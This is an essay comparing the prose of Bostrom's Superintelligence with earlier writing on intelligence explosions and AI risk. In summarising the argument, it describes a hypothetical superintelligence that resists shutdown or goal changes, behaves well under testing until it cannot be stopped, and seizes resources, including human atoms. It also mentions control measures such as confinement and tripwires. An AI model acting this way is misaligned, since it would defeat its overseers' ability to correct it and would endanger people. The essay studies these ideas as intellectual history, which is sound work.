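# The Academic Prose Style of Bostrom's Superintelligence and How It Argued for AI Risk

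## The book, its argument and the style it was written in

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) is about what could happen to humanity if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, argued that such machines could end human control of the future and perhaps human life, and that work to prevent this had to start well before anyone knew how to build them. Other people had been arguing much the same for years, mostly online and outside universities. Bostrom restated the case in the careful, qualified prose of academic philosophy, and a university press published it.

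### Bostrom and his book in 2014

The title page lists Bostrom as director of the Future of Humanity Institute and as a professor in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and the Oxford Martin School. He founded the institute in 2005, with money from the futurist and technology millionaire James Martin, to study humanity's long-term prospects, including how it might go extinct. According to the publisher's description, he had about 200 publications, had taught at Yale, and had a background in physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic as well as philosophy.

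According to *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile (Khatchadourian, 2015), Bostrom joined an online discussion group run by California's Extropy Institute in 1996, as a graduate student in London. The Extropians were a libertarian branch of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human lifespan, intellect and other capacities far beyond present limits. About a year later he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, a less libertarian and more scholarly body, for which he wrote approachable statements of transhumanist values. So he had practice in presenting unusual ideas to different audiences long before *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. His taste for precision went back further. As a student in Stockholm he worked on the analytic philosopher W. V. Quine, under an adviser who wrote "not clear" all over the margins of his papers and offered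 almost no other comment.

*Superintelligence* began as the AI chapter of a planned book on existential risks, which are threats that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The chapter kept growing until Bostrom moved it into its own file. The printed book has fifteen chapters in 260 pages, with 14 figures, 13 tables and 13 boxes, followed by more than 40 pages of endnotes. Oxford University Press marketed it to two readerships. The description on Akademika's page advertises original material based on new research and also promises general readers explanations of the new terms.

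Bostrom wrote in the preface that he had in mind "an earlier time-slice of myself" as his reader, and he doubted that he had managed to make the book easy. In a later interview with Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, he said he had aimed to draw attention to the risk, to break the problem into pieces that researchers could work on, and to give people a more realistic picture of humanity's future. The first aim calls for a wide public and the second for specialists, which may explain why the book falls somewhere between a monograph and a trade title.

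### The argument in outline

Bostrom spreads his central argument over chapters 2 to 9. Without its many qualifications it has six steps.

1. **Machine superintelligence is possible.** In lower case, "superintelligence" is an intellect far beyond human performance in nearly every field. Evolution produced general intelligence without aiming at it, so engineers who do aim at it should in principle be able to succeed, and the brain gives them a working model to copy. Bostrom does not claim that success is near. He estimates that replaying the relevant evolution on computers within a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, against about 3.4 × 10^16 for the fastest supercomputer of 2013. A cleverer search might cut that bill by five orders of magnitude or by twenty-five, and he concludes that evolution is no guide to dates.

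2. **It may arrive quickly once machines reach human level.** A machine that could do AI research could improve its own design, and the improved version could improve it again. The statistician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". As Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explains in a journal review, Bostrom treats the rate of growth as a fraction: the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the machine itself supplies most of the effort, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If difficulty rises in the same proportion, growth is merely steady.

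3. **The first such system may gain a decisive advantage.** With a fast enough takeoff, one project could pull so far ahead that nobody could stop it. It could then set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

4. **Its goals need not be humane.** This is the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A very capable machine might want nothing except more digits of pi. Such a goal is in fact easier to program than human flourishing, because a programmer can write a test for how many digits the machine has computed.

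5. **Most goals give it reasons to gather resources and resist interference.** A machine that cares only about pi will compute more digits if nobody switches it off, if nobody rewrites its goal, and if it has more hardware. Bostrom calls this the "instrumental convergence thesis". Human beings might get in the machine's way, and their bodies contain useful atoms.

6. **So people must solve the problem of control beforehand.** Testing the machine in a closed environment will not settle the matter, since a hostile machine that was clever enough would behave well until people could no longer stop it. Bostrom looks for safeguards that limit what the machine can do or shape what it wants, and he thinks humanity will probably get only one attempt.

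Bostrom joins steps 3, 4 and 5 at the start of chapter 8 and infers that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. He admits to "loose ends" in the reasoning, and Brundage, who admired the book, reported three early objections to it. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could outpace the rest of the world, because he saw intelligence as a collection of many separate skills with no single place to improve it. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding, her stand-in for effort, speeds up a technology. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested that machines might hit the same complexity barrier that already limits human minds. All three objections bear on steps 2 and 3, which careful wording could clarify but not settle, because they depend on facts about the future course of research that nobody had in 2014.

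### One claim in three registers

A writer can put any of these steps in many ways. The level and manner of language that a text adopts for its audience is its register. Here is one invented claim, roughly step 2, in three of them:

- *Popular:* "Once computers can build better computers, watch out: we could lose control of them in a matter of weeks."
- *Prophetic:* "The awakening of the machines is certain, and the age of human rule will end with it."
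- *Academic:* "If a machine became able to improve its own design, its abilities might outgrow those of its operators, who could then find it hard to correct."

The versions differ in vocabulary and in how strongly the writer commits to the claim. "Might" and "could" are hedges, words or phrases that weaken that commitment, while "certain" is a booster, which strengthens it. Bostrom quotes a passage containing a booster from Good, who wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

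The academic version is also a conditional claim ("if A, then B"). The writer claims that B follows from A without claiming that A is true. A critic who thinks no machine will ever improve its own design may find the sentence irrelevant, but has not refuted it. To refute it, the critic would have to show that such a machine would stay under its operators' control.

Hedges and conditionals often occur together and are easy to confuse. Good's sentence is a conditional with no hedge on the link, since he treats the explosion as beyond question if the machine is built. Suppose a writer thinks A has a 30 per cent chance of happening, and that B has a 90 per cent chance if A happens. The chance of B happening through A is then only 27 per cent, and a reader who remembers the 90 but forgets the "if" will be far more alarmed than the writer is.

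### Analytic prose and a complaint about it

The academic version is close to the style of analytic philosophy, which dominates English-language philosophy. Queloz and Krishnan, in *Williams's Debt to Wittgenstein*, treat it as a "group style", a set of shared habits like that of the Impressionists. They quote a definition by the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote in this style himself: argument, distinctions and moderately plain speech. Analytic philosophers define their main terms before relying on them, separate cases that ordinary talk runs together, and name or number their claims so that critics can attack them one at a time. They raise likely objections before critics do and keep an even tone whatever the subject. In *Ethics, a matter of style?*, his introduction to a 1990 French edition, Williams (2021) adds that they typically avoid the vivid and concrete, prefer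 a middle level of generality, and are not ashamed to seem unimaginative or even banal.

Most of these habits are visible on page 107 of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis. He gives it a name and a heading, and uses "more or less" twice in its wording. He says it does not depend on David Hume's theory of motivation or on the view that basic preferences cannot be irrational. He then defines "intelligence" as something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Because he makes no claim about rationality, the objection that a truly rational being would have better goals does not apply. The examples on the same page are less orthodox, being neither banal nor at a middle level of generality. One is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island.

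Williams thought that his colleagues carried the defensive part of this too far. In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, a lecture to the Royal Institute of Philosophy, Williams (2000) complained of a style that "seeks precision by total mind control". He meant that authors constantly tell readers how to take each sentence, trying to rule out every possible misreading, even those that would occur only to a malicious or hopelessly literal reader. He agreed that authors should consider objections, but found it odd that they left nearly all of them in the finished text for readers to work through. He blamed philosophers' combative training, the peculiar demands of the doctorate, and the pressure to publish, and he included himself in the criticism.

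He also suspected, more tentatively, that where philosophers look up to science, this style can serve as "a mimicry of scrupulous scientific procedures". People may persuade themselves that enough qualifications and counter-examples amount to the equivalent of a laboratory protocol. This part of the complaint applies most to Bostrom, who was writing about machines that did not exist and that nobody could experiment on. A caveat can make a claim more exact, but it can also make an untested claim look tested, and it is hard for readers to tell which it has done from the page alone.

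Unlike many philosophers, Bostrom had a reason to guard his prose against misreading, because people were misreading him. In 2015, Brundage complained that a run of opinion pieces had pointed to the weaknesses of current AI as if these answered Bostrom's worry, even though his argument allowed that highly intelligent machines might be decades away. His precautions were reasonable, but some readers still misunderstood him.

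### The writing that came before

Two bodies of earlier writing had covered the same subject. One of them, singularitarian writing, dates mostly from the 1990s and early 2000s and treats the singularity as an event to expect and work towards. "Singularity" is a loose name for a future point at which machine intelligence or accelerating technology transforms human affairs beyond prediction. Singularitarian writing reached a mass public in 2005 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's best-seller *The Singularity Is Near*, which, as Khatchadourian puts it, "prophesied a merging of man and machine".

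Rationalist writing means the essays on reasoning and AI that appeared on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong from 2006 onward, especially those by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Bostrom knew these essays first-hand. He thanks Yudkowsky in his acknowledgments and quotes him at length on page 106.

The author or an editor changed at least two chapter titles before the book was printed. In the advance table of contents that Akademika still carries, chapter 4 is "Singularity Dynamics" and chapter 15 is "Nut-Cutting Time". In the printed book they are "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion" and "Crunch time".

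Khatchadourian thought Bostrom's contribution was to impose "the rigors of analytic philosophy" on a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic thought, and he did not consider the book deeply original. But rigour can mean better reasoning or only more careful writing, and readers can easily mistake one for the other. How did Bostrom's prose differ from what singularitarians and rationalists had written about the same claims, and what effect did the difference have?

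## How the same claims were written before 2014

Two of Bostrom's claims were already old when he published them. The explosion claim is that self-improving machines would soon surpass human intelligence. The side-effect claim is that a machine indifferent to people could destroy them while doing something else, because it had a use for their surroundings or the atoms in their bodies. A statistician, a science-fiction writer, a teenager with a website and an inventor with best-selling books had all written about at least one of them. Their prose varies far more than their arguments, which overlap a good deal.

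### The explosion claim

The claim of an intelligence explosion is almost as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 that an "explosion" would "clearly occur" once a machine could design a better one. Later writers mostly quote Good's 1965 version. In a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, Good wrote that the paper grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, at a conference on biocommunications and a meeting of electrical engineers.

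Good (1965) made the argument in a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". An analytic philosopher might argue the same way, starting with a definition and drawing the conclusion from it. But the definition only implies that the machine is better than people at design. An intelligence explosion also requires that each generation of machines can find the next improvement without much more difficulty than the last. Good gave no argument for this and wrote only that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

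Elsewhere Good wrote as a statistician. He was a Bayesian, someone who starts from a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. According to Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, so that evidence could in principle change his mind. He wrote about his machine in the same way, calling it "more probable than not" that somebody would build it within the twentieth century. About the principles that later machines might devise, he wrote "who am I to guess". But he began the paper more polemically, declaring that the survival of man "depends on the early construction" of such a machine.

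Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, prepared *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He kept Good's reasoning but changed the wording from what a certain kind of machine could do to what will happen. His abstract predicts that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

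Vinge was more careful in the body of the paper than in the abstract, which mentions none of his doubts. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave the range because Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. He named Roger Penrose and John Searle as respected critics of machine intelligence, and he reported a dispute over whether the largest computers of 1992 fell three orders of magnitude short of the brain or as many as ten. He admitted that if the gap was ten, the singularity might never come. Then he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", since nobody could risk letting a rival get there first.

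Yudkowsky was seventeen when he took up the theme. In *Sites*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay "Staring into the Singularity" as "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth (in my humble opinion)". He revised it until at least May 2001, the date of *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, so some of the surviving lines may be later than 1996. Papworth (2005) copied out the opening in a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Yudkowsky begins with a question: if computing speeds double every two years, what happens when AIs are doing the research? In the next line he drops the "if" and states the doubling as a fact. He then restates it as a doubling every two years of work, and then every two subjective years of work, meaning years as the researcher experiences them. A machine that thinks twice as fast gets through two such years in one. The next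 doubling takes six months, the one after that three, "then 1.5 months", followed by the single word "Singularity".

The intervals of 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. In the terms Bostrom used in 2014, this requires the difficulty of adding a given amount of speed to fall in proportion as speed rises. Constant difficulty would give only exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. Yudkowsky doesn't argue for the stronger assumption in his opening, and a reader caught up in the shrinking intervals may not notice it. He put the date at 2021 and added that he would like to do it sooner. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile article, dates the forecast to 1996 and adds that he soon moved the date to 2025. Papworth was reminded of an old joke about Elvis impersonators, whose numbers had grown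 from 170 to 85,000. At that rate, they would make up a third of humanity by 2019. Her criticism of the method is fair and required no technical knowledge.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), written for the Singularity Institute, compared designing an AI to building a toll bridge. A cautious forecast of the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious design assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Yudkowsky concluded that a cautious AI designer should plan for a "hard takeoff", in which a machine reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours. This planning rule works even if a hard takeoff is unlikely. Yudkowsky also thought a hard takeoff was "actually the most likely scenario". The bridge analogy doesn't support that claim, and he referred readers to another of his papers for it.

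*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) placed the explosion claim inside a history of the universe in six epochs, from "Physics and Chemistry" to "The Universe Wakes Up", with self-improving AI as only one part. Its main evidence is a set of trend lines. An earlier Kurzweil essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, said that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the next century's worth of progress at today's rate will take only 25 years. (Smooth doubling gives about 30.) In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarked that Kurzweil would plot almost anything on a log scale, but granted that Kurzweil knew such curves eventually flatten. Kurzweil also softened the claim by describing the fifth epoch as a merger of technology with human intelligence, in which people who merge with the machines are not left behind.

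In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the matter with Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts as a book. Yudkowsky defined his term "foom" before using it, as a philosopher would, but in casual language. It meant a sudden local jump in ability that produced a machine "way the hell smarter than anything else around".

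### The side-effect claim

Writers took longer to work out the side-effect claim. Good allowed for danger only in a proviso, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the disturbing consequences. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He asked how bad things could get and answered "Well ... pretty bad." Extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest, since human-like minds might survive as components in larger machines, some of them doing nothing but signal processing. Vinge gave no mechanism by which a machine would wipe people out and relied entirely on the comparison with animals. Bostrom made a similar comparison in 2014 with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves,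 but he made it conditional on machines surpassing human brains.

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the same mailing list, Yudkowsky (1998) supplied a mechanism. He was still sure that superhuman minds, which he called "Powers", would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". They might do so even if people posed no threat, because "simple efficiency may require it". This is nearly the whole side-effect claim, sixteen years before *Superintelligence*. In sharp contrast to his later work, he asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. He ended with a programmer looking out on the "Final Dawn" and the line "I am become Singularity, Breaker of Dreams", adapted from Oppenheimer.

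Three years later Yudkowsky had turned the idea into a numbered failure mode. In the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", someone asks an AI to solve a famous mathematical problem. To get more computing power, the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into hardware, "exterminating humanity along the way". Yudkowsky analysed this as a subgoal overriding the goal it was supposed to serve, which he thought could happen in two ways. The AI might fail to look far enough ahead, which he considered less likely the more intelligent it became. Or the programmers might make the proof its only final goal, which would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". He also listed "convergent subgoals", which Bostrom later developed into his instrumental convergence thesis, but said they were "not a killer problem". His tone is cheerful throughout. A page after describing the catastrophe, he asked, "Isn't it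 fun knowing how all this stuff works?"

Bostrom used the same example the following year. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) has an entry headed "Badly programmed superintelligence", in which people tell a machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, "in the process killing the person who asked the question". He replaced the gibbering programmers with the mild remark that "we might make a mistake". *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a machine that converts the Earth and then parts of space into factories for paperclips. Bostrom used the mathematical version again in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, under Yudkowsky's name for it. The story barely changed in thirteen years, so comparing its versions is about as close as the subject gets to a controlled comparison of prose.

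Yudkowsky gave the claim its best-known wording in 2008, in a chapter for an Oxford University Press volume, where he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The reference to atoms dates from 1998, but the welcoming tone of that earlier version is gone. Kurzweil discussed the danger in a subsection called "Protection from 'Unfriendly' Strong AI", part of a chapter on the promise and peril of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

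### Announcing an event and teaching a reader

Singularitarian writers announced the Singularity as a coming event, with a capital letter and usually a date. In 1996 Yudkowsky's interim meaning of life was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target, though he preferred 2005, and invited readers to join a mailing list. He did not want anyone to mistake the plan for speculation, and wrote, "I intend to spend my life making it real." In a section on publicity, he considered whether to "tone down the Singularity meme" for fear of panicking people. He answered that this might make sense in introductory pages and in print, but that there was no point on the advanced websites. Even this kind of writing was sometimes hedged, as when Yudkowsky (1998) subtitled *Singularity Analysis* "A Series of Educated Guesses".

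Yudkowsky disowned nearly all of his writing from 1996 to 2001, in stages. By 1998 he thought that "Staring into the Singularity" had got "large chunks of it wrong". After he helped to found the Singularity Institute in 2000, he added a notice to *The Plan to Singularity* saying that much of it was obsolete. Later, on his personal website, he declared everything he had dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which includes *Creating Friendly AI*. He kept the side-effect claim but gave up the belief that a superintelligence would discover what was right and do it. He described this change in a series of posts that includes *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). The contrast between these early texts and *Superintelligence* is real, but it flatters Bostrom because Yudkowsky had given up on the texts years before the book was published.

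In the rationalist essays, Yudkowsky tried to teach people to reason because he thought they would not see the danger of AI until they stopped making certain mistakes. The essays rarely give dates for future events, and they often address the reader as "you". *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is a parable about a device that makes whatever outcome you specify more likely. Your mother is trapped in a burning building and you wish for her to be far away from it, so the building explodes and flings her body clear. You can reword the wish, but each new wording leaves another way for it to go wrong. The story contains no AI, so by the end the reader has worked through most of the reasoning behind the side-effect claim without accepting anything about computers.

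Vinge and Yudkowsky also made part of the case for the explosion claim through parables. In 1993 Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and to consider whether they could talk their way out. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky expanded much the same thought into a story in which very clever humans work out that they are living in a simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens, and escape. His website has a shorter parable, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people killed. By the same reasoning, a mind that can rewrite itself will tend to keep the goals it started with. *Superintelligence* presents this idea under the heading "Goal-content integrity".

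The direct address can be more solemn. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky describes the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules, and supposes that you run one large enough to hold sentient creatures. He asks, "Could you, by creating a simulated universe, escape the reach of God?" He wants the reader to feel that nothing in the laws of physics guarantees a tolerable outcome for simulated creatures or for people. Academic philosophers also use thought experiments, some just as strange, but they usually say which premise the case is meant to support and rarely aim to change the reader as a person.

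The blogs also let real opponents reply, whereas an academic writing a monograph has to imagine an objector and answer him. In the 2008 debate, Hanson made his objections in his own posts and did not concede.

### The texts side by side

The table compares how these writers presented the two claims. The entries for feeling are judgements based on the wording, not evidence of what readers felt.

| Text | Vocabulary | Confidence | Organisation | Sources | Feeling it invites |
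|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "Ultraintelligent machine", "intelligence explosion" | Explosion certain if the machine exists; the machine itself "more probable than not" by 2000 | Definition and inference, inside a technical paper | Numbered academic references | Curiosity, some urgency |
| Vinge, 1993 | "Singularity", "Post-Human era", "runaway" | High in the abstract, qualified in the body | Essay under headings, two of them questions or near it | Thirty annotated entries, nine of them fiction | Awe and dread |
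| Yudkowsky, "Staring into the Singularity", 1996 | "Singularity", "subjective years" | Very high, with a single year | Countdown in one-line statements | None in the opening | Impatience |
| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | "Friendly AI", "supergoal", "computronium" | Hard takeoff "most likely"; disaster avoidable | Numbered sections, FAQ, long glossary | Research papers alongside novels and films | Responsibility, delight in the problem |
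| Kurzweil, 2005 | "Singularity", "epochs", "accelerating returns" | Very high, from trend lines | Epochs and trends, then replies to critics | About 100 pages of endnotes | Hope and excitement |
| Yudkowsky, blog essays, 2007–2009 | "Foom", "you", everyday words | High on the danger, few dates | Short linked posts, parables, debate | Mostly links to other posts | Alertness to one's own errors |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 | "Intelligence explosion", "singleton", named theses | Catastrophe a plausible default, with "loose ends" | Fifteen chapters with tables and boxes | More than 40 pages of endnotes | Sober concern |

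The notes column separates Bostrom from his predecessors much less well than some of the others. Kurzweil's notes run from page 497 to the index on page 603, more than twice the length of Bostrom's. He also thanked a panel of "peer expert readers", and his last chapter answers fourteen named criticisms, from incredulity to holism. On organisation and sources alone, *The Singularity Is Near* might seem the more scholarly book. Its headings are clearly less academic, and include "Ich bin ein Singularitarian" and "Get Eighty Trillion Dollars—Limited Time Only".

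Vinge's bibliography differs from Bostrom's in content as well as length. Its numbered list includes *Dune* and a Larry Niven story alongside Searle's paper on minds and programs, and one entry begins "Help! I can't find the source". Vinge was being candid, and science-fiction writers had thought about these questions before most academics did. But the list doesn't help a sceptical reader tell which sources are evidence and which are illustration.

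*Superintelligence* differs from the earlier writing in its vocabulary, stated confidence and emotional tone. Brundage called it markedly more up to date, clear, rigorous and comprehensive than the earlier literature. Only "clear" is plainly about prose, and it would be hard to write more clearly than Good did in his few lines of 1965.

### Academic prose before the book

Bostrom had been writing about AI in the style of *Superintelligence* since the 1990s. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) opens with a definition, compares estimates of the brain's processing power, and works out when computers would match them. In the tone of an engineering estimate, it concludes that there is a case for expecting superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century". That is very nearly Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, though a reader judging by tone would have expected their forecasts to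 be decades apart.

Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003 are just as dry. He sorted threats to humanity into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", and described the danger of the paperclip machine as a failure to give it "the supergoal of philanthropy", using a term from *Creating Friendly AI*. *Existential Risks* appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, so at that stage he was writing dryly for readers who needed little persuading.

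Bostrom also used most of the 2014 book's style when writing for the general public, without a university press requiring it. In 2009 the website Edge asked a number of thinkers what would change everything, and he answered with a short essay called "Superintelligence". The essay has no notes. It begins "Intelligence is a big deal" and soon calls brain power "arguably" the chief limit on the growth of civilisation. Bostrom writes that human-level AI "does not seem imminent" and might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, so people should give each possibility "some non-trivial degree of credence". He puts "the singularity hypothesis" in quotation marks and presents it as one type of scenario. Within that scenario he writes boldly, with superintelligence arriving in "weeks, hours", but he calls whether the result would be good or bad "an open question". He uses one colourful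 metaphor, in which every human invention passes through "the birth canal of the human intellect".

Yudkowsky, by contrast, changed his prose with the venue. His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. He wrote it around the same time as the blog essays, but it has a reference list and, by his own description, considerable background in the cognitive sciences. He spends pages on experiments about biased judgement before he gets to machines. The sentence people remember from the chapter, the one about atoms, would have suited the blog.

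Others were moving in the same direction. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge sorted possible transitions into soft takeoffs, which take years, and hard ones. He presented the alternatives as "what if" questions, though he still illustrated most of them with science fiction. By 2010 the Singularity Institute was attributing claims that Yudkowsky had once simply asserted. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins its abstract with what Good "proposed" in 1965, and mentions the singularity only as a name that "later authors", including Vinge and Kurzweil, had given to his idea. The philosopher David Chalmers published a long journal article on the subject the same year.

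## Dropping the language of singularity and transhumanism

Bostrom discusses the word "singularity" on the first two pages of *Superintelligence* and seldom uses it again. On page 1 he says that the book is not about "technological acceleration", "exponential growth" or other notions grouped under "the singularity". On page 2 he notes that Vinge and Kurzweil have made the idea widely known, and complains that people have used the word "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it has acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". (Millenarians expect a blessed age to replace the present order of the world.) Since most of this is irrelevant to his argument, he proposes to use more precise words instead.

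The main reason Bostrom gives for avoiding "singularity" is that the word is ambiguous. His joke about its aura suggests that he also didn't want to be associated with some of the people who used it. Readers who connected the word with Kurzweil's hopes of merging with machines might have dismissed *Superintelligence* as more of the same. He may also have avoided it simply because it made people think of utopia, and he was writing mostly about danger.

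Bostrom kept some of the material usually associated with the word "singularity". He reports Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 250 and then by a factor of about 140. Another fall on that scale would reduce it to about two weeks. A graph on the next page shows world output staying flat for most of ten thousand years and then rising steeply. Bostrom writes that he puts little weight on this pattern and that his case "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". Even so, the book presents three pages of the kind of evidence Kurzweil used before it presents any other evidence.

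### Nine meanings

For the complaint on page 2, Bostrom cites only *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) by Anders Sandberg, his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, including accelerating technological growth, the emergence of superintelligence, and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict anything. Another is the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow down, which is close to the opposite of what most people mean.

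People who liked the word "singularity" were also trying to clarify its meanings. Sandberg thought these fell into three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He credited Bostrom with noticing this in 1998. Yudkowsky had described the same three "schools" in 2007, and *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to Friendly AI, used Yudkowsky's division.

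The survey supports the charge of confusion. Two people could agree that the singularity was coming while one expected rapid economic growth and the other expected machines to take over. Sandberg also reported that the idea's reputation suffered because critics misunderstood the term. In mathematics a singularity is, roughly, a point where some quantity becomes infinite, and critics who thought the idea meant infinite progress dismissed it as physically impossible. Sandberg found few people, if any, who believed in literally infinite progress. He mentioned critics who wanted to abolish the term, but he kept using it himself.

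Bostrom later uses "singularity" in its mathematical sense, in a box on page 76. He supposes that people put a constant effort *c* into improving a machine, that the machine adds an effort equal to its own intelligence *I*, and that the difficulty of improving it falls as 1/*I*. Growth is effort divided by difficulty, so it equals (*c* + *I*) × *I*. Bostrom picks a value of *c* that would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months if people did all the work. Once the machine is contributing as much as they are, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and after 18 months *I* is infinite. He calls this a "positive singularity" and adds that physical limits would prevent it. As the human share of the effort becomes negligible, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 countdown, but Bostrom states the assumption about difficulty that Yudkowsky had left out.

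### An earlier title for chapter 4

The word "singularity" seems to have been dropped from the chapter titles rather late. Oxford University Press Canada's catalogue page still shows a provisional list of thirteen chapters, the fourth titled "Singularity Dynamics". Akademika's list includes the same chapter title but runs to chapter 15. If the shorter list is older, the title stayed when the book was reorganised and changed only afterwards. The printed title, "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion", also describes the contents better, since kinetics is the branch of chemistry that deals with how fast reactions go.

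The lists show that "singularity" was a working label for part of the book until fairly close to publication, but not who removed it or why. The change may have been made only for consistency, since Bostrom renounces the word on page 2 and it would have appeared in the title of chapter 4. Other titles changed for reasons unrelated to singularitarians. "Roads to Superintelligence" became "Paths to superintelligence", and "Intellectual Superpowers" became "Cognitive superpowers".

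Bostrom does not seem to have toned down his language in general. A chapter called "Achieving a Controlled Detonation" also disappeared, but the published description of his book still includes the question of how one could "achieve a controlled detonation". And "intelligence explosion" is hardly a calmer phrase than "singularity". It does have a more respectable origin, which Bostrom emphasizes by introducing I. J. Good, who coined it, as the chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team.

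### What Bostrom replaced and what he kept

The table gives four terms from the earlier writing and the ones that Bostrom generally preferred.

| Earlier term | What it meant | Bostrom's usual term | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | Any of Sandberg's nine meanings | Intelligence explosion, machine superintelligence | Selects one group of meanings |
| Friendly AI | AI with reliably benevolent goals | Control problem, motivation selection, value loading | Widens the subject to include ways of confining a machine |
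| Hard takeoff, "foom" | A leap to superintelligence in weeks or less; with "foom", in one place | Fast takeoff, decisive strategic advantage | Separates speed from concentration of power |
| Uploading | Moving a person's mind into a computer | Whole brain emulation | Leaves open whether the person survives |

Bostrom's more polite terms also separate two claims that "foom" had combined. He defines a fast takeoff only by its length, as one that takes hours, days or weeks, and discusses in a separate chapter whether one project would then have a "decisive strategic advantage". A critic can therefore accept that a takeoff would be fast but deny that one project would dominate.

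"Uploading" also suggests that the person who is scanned is the same person who then exists in the computer, which is a disputable claim about personal identity. Emulating a brain means only reproducing its workings closely enough to get similar behaviour, which is all Bostrom needs for an argument about machine intelligence.

Bostrom's "control problem" is a broader term than Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI", which it replaced. "Friendly AI" referred to a particular solution, giving the machine good goals that it would keep as it improved itself. The "control problem" also covers confining the machine, limiting its abilities, and setting tripwires that shut it down if it shows signs of danger, so the term also suited people who thought Yudkowsky's solution was hopeless.

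*Superintelligence* uses no other term in place of "transhumanism" and has no index entry for the word, but it covers much of the same subject matter. Chapter 2 discusses embryo selection, drugs that might improve thinking, and brain implants, mostly under the heading "Biological cognition". Whoever compiled the index was willing to use loaded terms for these topics, since it has an entry for "eugenics", a far more damaging word than "transhumanism", and refers readers from "human–machine interface" to "cyborg".

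Bostrom also kept a good deal of specialised vocabulary:

- "Singleton", his own term for a world with one decision-maker at the top.
- "Seed AI", a modest first system that is able to improve itself.
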